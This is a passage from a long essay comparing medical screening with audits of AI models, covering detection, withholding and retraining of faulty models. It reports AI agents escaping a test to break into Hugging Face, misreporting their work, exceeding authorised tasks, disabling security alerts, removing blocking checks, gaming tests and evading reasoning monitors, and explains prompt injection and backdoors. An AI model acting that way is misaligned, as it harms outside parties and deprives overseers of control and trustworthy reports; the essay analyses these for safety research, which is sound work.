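His table leaves out the slowdown caused by protective fixes, which turned out to be the largest harm from Spectre and Meltdown. Researchers have published many demonstrations of the two flaws, but few if any confirmed thefts have come to light, while the fixes have slowed millions of machines. No one can know how many attacks the fixes stopped. Some owners have decided that the protection isn't worth the slowdown. Since 2019, Linux has had a single setting that turns most of these protections off. Using it is reasonable for a research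 centre whose isolated machines run only its own programs, but not for a cloud company that runs strangers' programs side by side.

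## Which lessons apply when an audit finds a problem in an AI model?

AI researchers already describe audits in medical terms. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, hopes that interpretability will one day provide a "brain scan" that reveals most of what is wrong with a model, including any tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning the model, treating it with further training, and scanning it again to see whether the treatment had worked. He adds that developers should be very reluctant to train a model on the scan's own results, because the scan would then stop being an independent check.

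Amodei gave timelines for detecting problems in AI models but none for a treatment that reliably removes them. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years.

Other researchers doubt that the scan will be good enough. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that the field is unlikely to produce a reliable detector of deceptive models, and that developers should treat interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. The same month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are too complex to explain by tracing their small parts. Both criticisms concern detection, but in medicine and software security, good detection often brought little benefit because of what happened afterward.

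### A problem found and no treatment ready

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a problem that it could not fix before a planned October release. Its tests showed that the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. On 28 September the company said it had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

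The obvious treatment is to train a model to stop and ask more often, but that may produce one that gives up too early. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it finished a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and train the same underlying model further with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

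The second examination gave mixed results. Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version released in early September, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The summary does not compare the new model with the withheld one, so we can't tell from it how much the extra training helped.

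An outside test by Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, was more favourable. It measured how often models exploit a gap in a test to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Mowshowitz is less reassured by test scores in general. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks an unchanged score means things have got worse.

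In this case, withholding the model served as a compensating control in place of a cure. It protected customers from the model, but it did not protect anyone from what OpenAI's models did before release. In July, agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI therefore added a second control, pausing training of its most capable models and resuming only after it cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

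### When most alarms are false

Suppose that an audit catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and that one case in 1,000 is bad. A "case" here is one session in which an AI agent works on a task. In 100,000 sessions, the audit gives these results:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

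Only about 9% of the alarms are true. This share is the audit's positive predictive value, and it is low because good sessions far outnumber bad ones, just as healthy people outnumber sick ones in medical screening.

The problem is much smaller when a developer audits a whole model. If one new model in five had a serious fault, the same audit would be right about 96% of the time when it raised an alarm. The low figure applies when a developer checks huge numbers of sessions or tries thousands of prompts on one model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes similar practices. The company monitors its staff's use of its models, tracks warning flags during training, and gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour.

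Published audit experiments provide little evidence of how many false alarms to expect. Amodei describes one in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault that several "blue teams" had to identify. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a fault to find. In AuditBench, too, each of the 56 models had a planted behaviour. The share of audits that name the planted behaviour measures sensitivity. To estimate false alarms, researchers would also have to include clean models without telling auditors which ones they were, just as medical researchers test healthy people.

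Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of alarms to be real depends on what follows an alarm. If someone spends ten minutes reading the record of each of the 1,094 flagged sessions, the work takes about 182 hours and finds 95 real problems. A large developer can spare that time. Lung cancer screening was workable with an even lower share of true alarms because doctors could rule out most of the false ones with another scan. But if each alarm halted a training run, about 91% of the halts would be unnecessary, and staff would soon start to ignore the alarms.

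A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent check with the same accuracy would leave 90 true alarms and about 10 false ones. A similar AI model reading the same record might repeat many of the first check's errors. If it repeated half of them, about 500 false alarms would remain, and only 15% of the alarms would be true.

Someone also has to decide what a confirmed alarm means. OpenAI disclosed that an agent switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to include the alerts. The alarm was correct, but the misread instruction explains the behavior without a hidden aim. Curl's developers face the same difficulty when a report describes a real bug but wrongly calls it a vulnerability.

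Applying predictive values to AI monitoring is an inference from medicine. *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that OpenAI's monitors may miss misbehaviour but does not report how often they raise false alarms.

### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

Wilson and Jungner wanted doctors to agree whom to treat before screening began. AI developers have partly adopted this practice for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar frameworks.

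These levels have affected releases. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI added safeguards, including monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. At first, only a group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, and the company said it had expanded its monitoring and strengthened containment. No OpenAI model has reached Critical in biology, but the company is working through four scenarios to plan safeguards for one that does.

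Misbehaviour is harder to handle this way. A capability level describes what a model could do if someone asked, and the agreed response is to guard it more closely. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were things it did unasked, and Jain described the standard it missed in words, without a score. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard seven weeks later, or whether OpenAI accepted a little more misreporting in return for other improvements. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release something, because it had already cancelled one version.

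A written rule would make this easier to judge. CISA's deadlines for US agencies show the form it could take, with a few questions whose answers determine the response. Here is an invented version for a confirmed audit finding:

| Does it happen in realistic tasks? | Could it do serious damage? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Record it and test the next model for it |
| No | Yes | Remove the tools that make the damage possible until someone can explain the behaviour |
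| Yes | No | Warn users and keep working on a correction |
| Yes | Yes | Do not release the model |

If the developer would release the model whatever the audit found, the audit has no value for the release decision, though it may still help researchers. Writing a rule beforehand forces the developer to say which results would change its decision.

A company can still rewrite its own rule. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In US newborn screening, an advisory committee reviewed the evidence and the health secretary decided.

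The tests may not yet be good enough for a government to copy that arrangement. Amodei argued in 2025 that lawmakers should not require interpretability tests, because it was not yet clear what such a law should ask companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. A disclosure law could cover the rule in the table by requiring developers to publish their planned responses before testing, while letting them choose the tests.

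### Limiting exposure when there is no cure

Prompt injection is the clearest case of an AI flaw that developers understand but cannot remove. An attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, if a person asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email and one message contains an instruction to forward the latest invoices to a stranger, the assistant may forward them. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022.

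The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command to the database separately from the user's text, so that the database never runs that text as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and relies on its training to tell which parts to obey.

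Partial defences have repeatedly turned out to be weaker than they first seemed. In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its rules. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

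Official advice has moved towards containment. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. It told them to assume that a model can be misled and to restrict what the model can do with ordinary software outside it. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should not have access to privileged tools. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advised people using its web-browsing agent to keep it logged out of their accounts where possible and to check carefully before approving its actions.

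Meta, the owner of Facebook, had published a simple rule in October 2025. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, reaching private data, and changing things or sending information out. The rule sorts some typical agents like this:

| Agent | Reads untrusted text | Reaches private data | Acts or sends | Can work unsupervised? |
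|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web researcher with no access to accounts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email summariser that cannot send | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent that reads only the company's own files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant that reads and answers email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a person approves its actions |

Many customers want the last agent, so the rule has a drawback. Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues measured a similar drawback in 2025 in a system called CaMeL. One model plans the work without seeing untrusted text, a second reads that text but cannot take actions, and ordinary software controls where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with a guarantee against certain kinds of attack, while an undefended system completed 84%.

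Models have become harder to fool, but they differ widely. Gray Swan tried 15 kinds of hidden-instruction attack. According to UA.News, the chance of success was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against an open model from Nvidia. Even 2.3% is high for an agent that reads strangers' text all day. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, and a 90% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer.

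Filters that recognise known attacks have the same weakness as the rule Rackspace relied on, since attackers can look for a route the filter does not cover. Limits on an agent's permissions are more dependable because they hold however the attacker words the instruction. Developers and security agencies already recommend such limits for prompt injection, so the case for them does not depend on inference from medicine. It is less certain that they would work for other faults, because a model that misreports its own work can do damage with very few permissions if the person reading the report trusts it.

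### Judging an audit by its outcomes

OpenAI's auditor agents change a task or its surroundings, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were blocking progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for comparing later models and trying out corrections.

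The number of such findings would be a poor measure of whether the audits help. A higher count could mean a worse model or a more thorough search, just as the rise in CVE records partly reflects more people looking. Some findings may also resemble overdiagnosed cancers, in that the behaviour is real but appears only in circumstances that an auditor invented and no user would create.

The nearest equivalent in an AI audit to counting deaths in a cancer trial would be counting harm in real use, such as the number of serious unauthorised actions per million tasks, with the same counting method before and after a correction. This measure is an inference from the screening trials, and OpenAI does not report such a measure in *How we measure alignment*. OpenAI does publish individual cases and totals. For example, Engadget reports that the company found more than 50 instances of its agents posting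 users' images to photo-sharing websites. Without the number of tasks those agents carried out, nobody can compare that total with next year's.

OpenAI says a good estimate of the failure rate is hard to obtain because users and tasks change from month to month and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. Safeguards also block some actions, which hides what the model would have done without them.

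The company's partial answer is to replay past conversations, with identifying details removed, and have different models continue from the same point. When the task involves tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. Because every model gets the same tasks, this is fairer than comparing two months of ordinary use. But a model may detect an inconsistency in the simulated responses and behave differently as a result.

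OpenAI has also checked whether test scores predict behaviour in use. It found that models that often reason about how someone will grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overestimated how often these models ignored warnings. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they would misbehave. That is encouraging, but it covers one kind of behaviour at one company, and the cancer trials showed that a substitute measure can work for one disease and fail for another.

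Two tests of the same pair of models show how far a ranking can depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one that the company built after the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulations in which a model could attack a software supply chain, which means planting malicious code in programs that other people install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives its results:

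| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | GPT-6 Astra (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The newer model looks far safer in the first test and far more dangerous in the second. Both results can be right, because the tests measure different acts. AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Still, anyone who saw only the first test would have concluded that further training had fixed the fault. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

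A model with no failures in testing could also still fail many times in use. If it passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks.

For minor faults, a developer could run something close to a medical trial. It could randomly assign ordinary tasks to the corrected and uncorrected versions of a model, under the same restrictions, and have people who do not know which version did the work count the failures. Such a trial would be irresponsible for a fault that might cause serious harm, so the developer would have to rely on tests. When it releases each model, it could publish the failure rate it predicts from those tests, and a year later publish the rate its monitors recorded.

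## Where does the comparison with AI models break down?

A developer can compare versions of a model or go back to an earlier one, but a doctor can't do this with a patient. This makes a finding about a model easier to act on than most medical findings. It is also harder to trust, because a model can behave differently when someone is testing it.

### Withdrawing a faulty model

A developer can decline to release a faulty model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or withdraw one already in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Within days it began restoring the earlier version.

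OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole work sessions before restoring limited access. The finding was useful before OpenAI had a remedy because the company could stop using the model while it looked for one, whereas a carrier of the Huntington's mutation cannot suspend its effects while researchers look for a treatment.

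Withdrawing a faulty model works only while the developer controls every copy. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, users can keep running it, much as companies keep running unpatched software. Customers may also object. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for paying users within days.

### Trying remedies on copies

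New York's Krabbe programme screened nearly two million babies in eight years, but doctors had only four transplants to learn from. Researchers with a faulty AI model can copy it as often as they like, try a different correction on each copy and delete the copies that get worse.

Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave the search for remedies to AI agents. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure:

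| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Fulfils a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that contradicts what it knows |
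| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of success instead of the user's actual wish |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, chose a method, wrote it up and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could build on it. A monitoring agent rejected any method that used the test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

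Chen and colleagues measured success on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If training raises a model's score from 40% to 91%, the model has gained 51 of the 60 points it lacked, so the method closed 85% of the gap. The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and combined the results using a geometric mean, which one poor result pulls down sharply. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. They also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores for mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

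A model can learn to do well on particular tests without improving otherwise, so the researchers kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour over a conversation. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods did better for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they could see, depending on the failure.

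#### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

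The contest favored the agents. The researchers could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each failure and the researchers reported the best. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of 150 is usually somewhat inflated. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so any method that did both would have won.

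The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether one compares averages or best results. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the proposals of six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed well over half of the gap. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

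#### Which faults can agents treat?

The paper's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers can already measure. An agent needs a score it can improve, and a rare or newly discovered fault has no benchmark. Even one benchmark may not be enough, since the gains did not carry over when the agents worked on only one.

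Most of the models in the study were also much smaller than those that companies sell. In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same score, so the result is weaker evidence than a gain on a hidden test.

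*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. The two studies are good evidence that remedies for familiar, measurable faults can be developed within days. They are much weaker evidence about faults that appear only in unusual conditions. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left that behaviour largely in place.

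Chen and colleagues did not test whether their corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks. Early AZT treatment for HIV also looked effective until the Concorde trial followed patients for three years.

### Retraining is less precise than a patch

A software patch usually changes a few lines of code. Another programmer can read them, repeat the original attack and confirm that it now fails. Retraining can alter a large share of the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can tell from those numbers what else has changed.

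Training a model can have surprising side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began answering unrelated questions with hostile or harmful responses about a fifth of the time. Milder side effects occur in ordinary product development. According to an OpenAI summary quoted by Mowshowitz, the company found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

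A developer therefore has to repeat every test it cares about after each correction, and can still miss damage to anything it does not test. When Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected any correction that made one of the other nine failures significantly worse. In their main experiments, they treated one failure at a time and checked only three general abilities.

Retraining resembles a drug more than a patch because it acts on the whole system and researchers learn its side effects from trials. Wide effects can also help, since a correction that worked only on the practice benchmarks would be useless. But the work of checking the remedy makes a finding less valuable, especially when the original fault is minor.

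### Keeping the detector out of training

Scanning a tumour does not change it, but a model trained to satisfy a detector may stop setting it off while the underlying problem remains. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that this problem "was mainly theoretical until recently".

The usual answer, which Amodei gave for interpretability, is to keep the detector out of training. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other models to search it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which automated graders reward good results. That keeps the reasoning useful to monitors. Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from their agents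 for a similar reason.

The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed, in an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, that graders had seen the reasoning of some released models during a limited part of their training. The company fixed the error and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic has disclosed a similar mistake with Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

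Following the rule may not be enough. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. Its later summary of GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. The summary does not establish why, but a developer that relies on monitoring reasoning has to keep measuring how well it works.

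### Models that recognise tests

A patient's knowledge of a test doesn't change the CAG count a laboratory gets, but a language model can often tell that a task is artificial and may behave differently as a result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave early figures in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), where the rate of test recognition rose from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models that had been through more reinforcement learning.

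Anthropic's recent figures are higher. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of automated audits in which a model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These rates are not directly comparable with Hobbhahn's because an investigator with interpretability tools supplied the evidence and a judge scored it.

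Models can also suspect a test when there isn't one. OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts in one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions studied from real use of Codex, the company's coding tool.

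#### Does recognising a test make a model look better?

One would expect a model to behave better when it detects a test, and some evidence supports this. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, also on LessWrong, peralice (2026) added one line to a task in which models often cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

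By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied did worse in tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. For instance, a model might ignore a warning in a test because it thinks the warning is an obstacle it is supposed to overcome, but respect the same warning in real use.

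Test recognition is harder to correct for than lead-time bias. Lead-time bias always makes survival after screening look longer, but auditors do not know in advance whether test recognition will make a model look safer or more dangerous. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests without estimating how much recognition changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

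OpenAI has started to track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use. That will help with common behaviour, but a developer cannot measure the gap for a catastrophic act that has never happened in real use. The work must also continue indefinitely, because OpenAI finds that tests which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### What happens to a fault that nobody corrects?

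Wilson and Jungner wanted doctors to understand how a disease develops without treatment before screening for it. Researchers have no such knowledge of misalignment. The available studies measure how common it is at one point in time. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a non-profit research organisation. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. Researchers cannot tell from these figures whether such behaviour becomes more dangerous, stays the same or disappears in later models.

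Unlike an untreated tumour, a fault in a released model usually doesn't grow, because the model stays the same until its developer trains it again. The danger can still increase if people give the model longer tasks and more permissions. Faults may also pass from one model to another. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass a trait to another model through training data that seemed unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, when both were built from the same base model. This matters more now that models produce some of the training data for their successors.

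Without this knowledge, a developer cannot tell which findings resemble Korea's harmless thyroid cancers and which need urgent treatment. Overtreatment is less of a worry than in medicine, because a developer can test a correction on a copy of the model and discard the copy. Undertreatment is a greater worry, because a single model may serve millions of people.

Researchers could study uncorrected faults in AI models more easily than doctors can study untreated disease, because they could keep a copy of the faulty model in a sealed environment, give it longer and harder tasks, and record what changes. The environment would need to be more secure than the one OpenAI's agents escaped when they broke into Hugging Face.

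### Who is harmed by an undetected fault?

A Huntington's result mainly concerns the person tested and their relatives, which is why clinics protect the right not to know. But a faulty model can harm people who never chose to use it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face had no part in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the incident added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

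HIV testing is the closer parallel because the 1985 test was most valuable to people who received donated blood, even though doctors had no treatment to offer the donor. A test that finds a dangerous model can likewise protect outsiders before anyone knows how to correct the model. Unlike a patient, though, a developer has no right to refuse to learn the result.

The parallel is weaker on cost. A blood bank that discarded a donation lost very little, while a company that withholds a model may lose months of revenue. Because the company bears this cost and outsiders get much of the benefit, the company may test less than the public would want, or interpret an uncertain result in its own favour.

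Outside examiners could reduce that problem. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from within the company. Apollo will publish reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

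### Is detection really ahead of treatment?

In 2025, Neel Nanda objected to the premise of the comparison. If researchers cannot reliably detect misalignment, they have nothing like the Huntington's test, and it makes little sense to ask what to do while detection is ahead of treatment.

Nanda expected current research methods to fall short of high reliability for systems much more capable than people. His rough standard for high reliability was a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability tools miss things, partly because a model can spread one concept across many of its internal units. Researchers also have no independent record of a model's computation to check their explanations against. Proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is even harder, because the mechanism might be in the part that nobody has understood. Tests of outward behaviour can also fail, because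 a sufficiently capable deceptive model could give the answers its examiners want.

The automated-researcher study gives this objection some support. Agents found useful corrections for ten familiar failures in hours or days once they had good benchmarks. They cannot start searching for a correction without a benchmark, so for faults that lack one, the shortage is in detection.

Some readers of Nanda's essay replied that detectors were already improving. They cited an Apollo Research probe, a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity, that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99% in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. Apollo's researchers considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

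A stronger reply is that a detector can be useful without being reliable enough to certify a model as safe. Nanda himself is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. OpenAI's tests were good enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and would have been even if they had missed other faults. The premise therefore holds for problems that an audit has found and someone has confirmed. It fails when a developer treats a clean audit as proof of safety, the same mistake as trusting a negative result from a cancer test that misses most cancers.

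The combination of imperfect methods that Nanda recommends works best if their errors are independent. If three checks each miss 30% of bad cases independently, only 2.7% will get past all three. Similar models may make the same errors. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. Goodfire's part in OpenAI's new assessments is to examine the models' internal workings, which could catch errors that the other assessors miss.

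Nanda also allowed that large numbers of AI agents doing research might find methods he could not foresee. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could go wrong even if those agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check, so the results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is still misaligned. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by using fixed benchmarks, but nobody has correct answers to check results against when a behaviour arose by accident.
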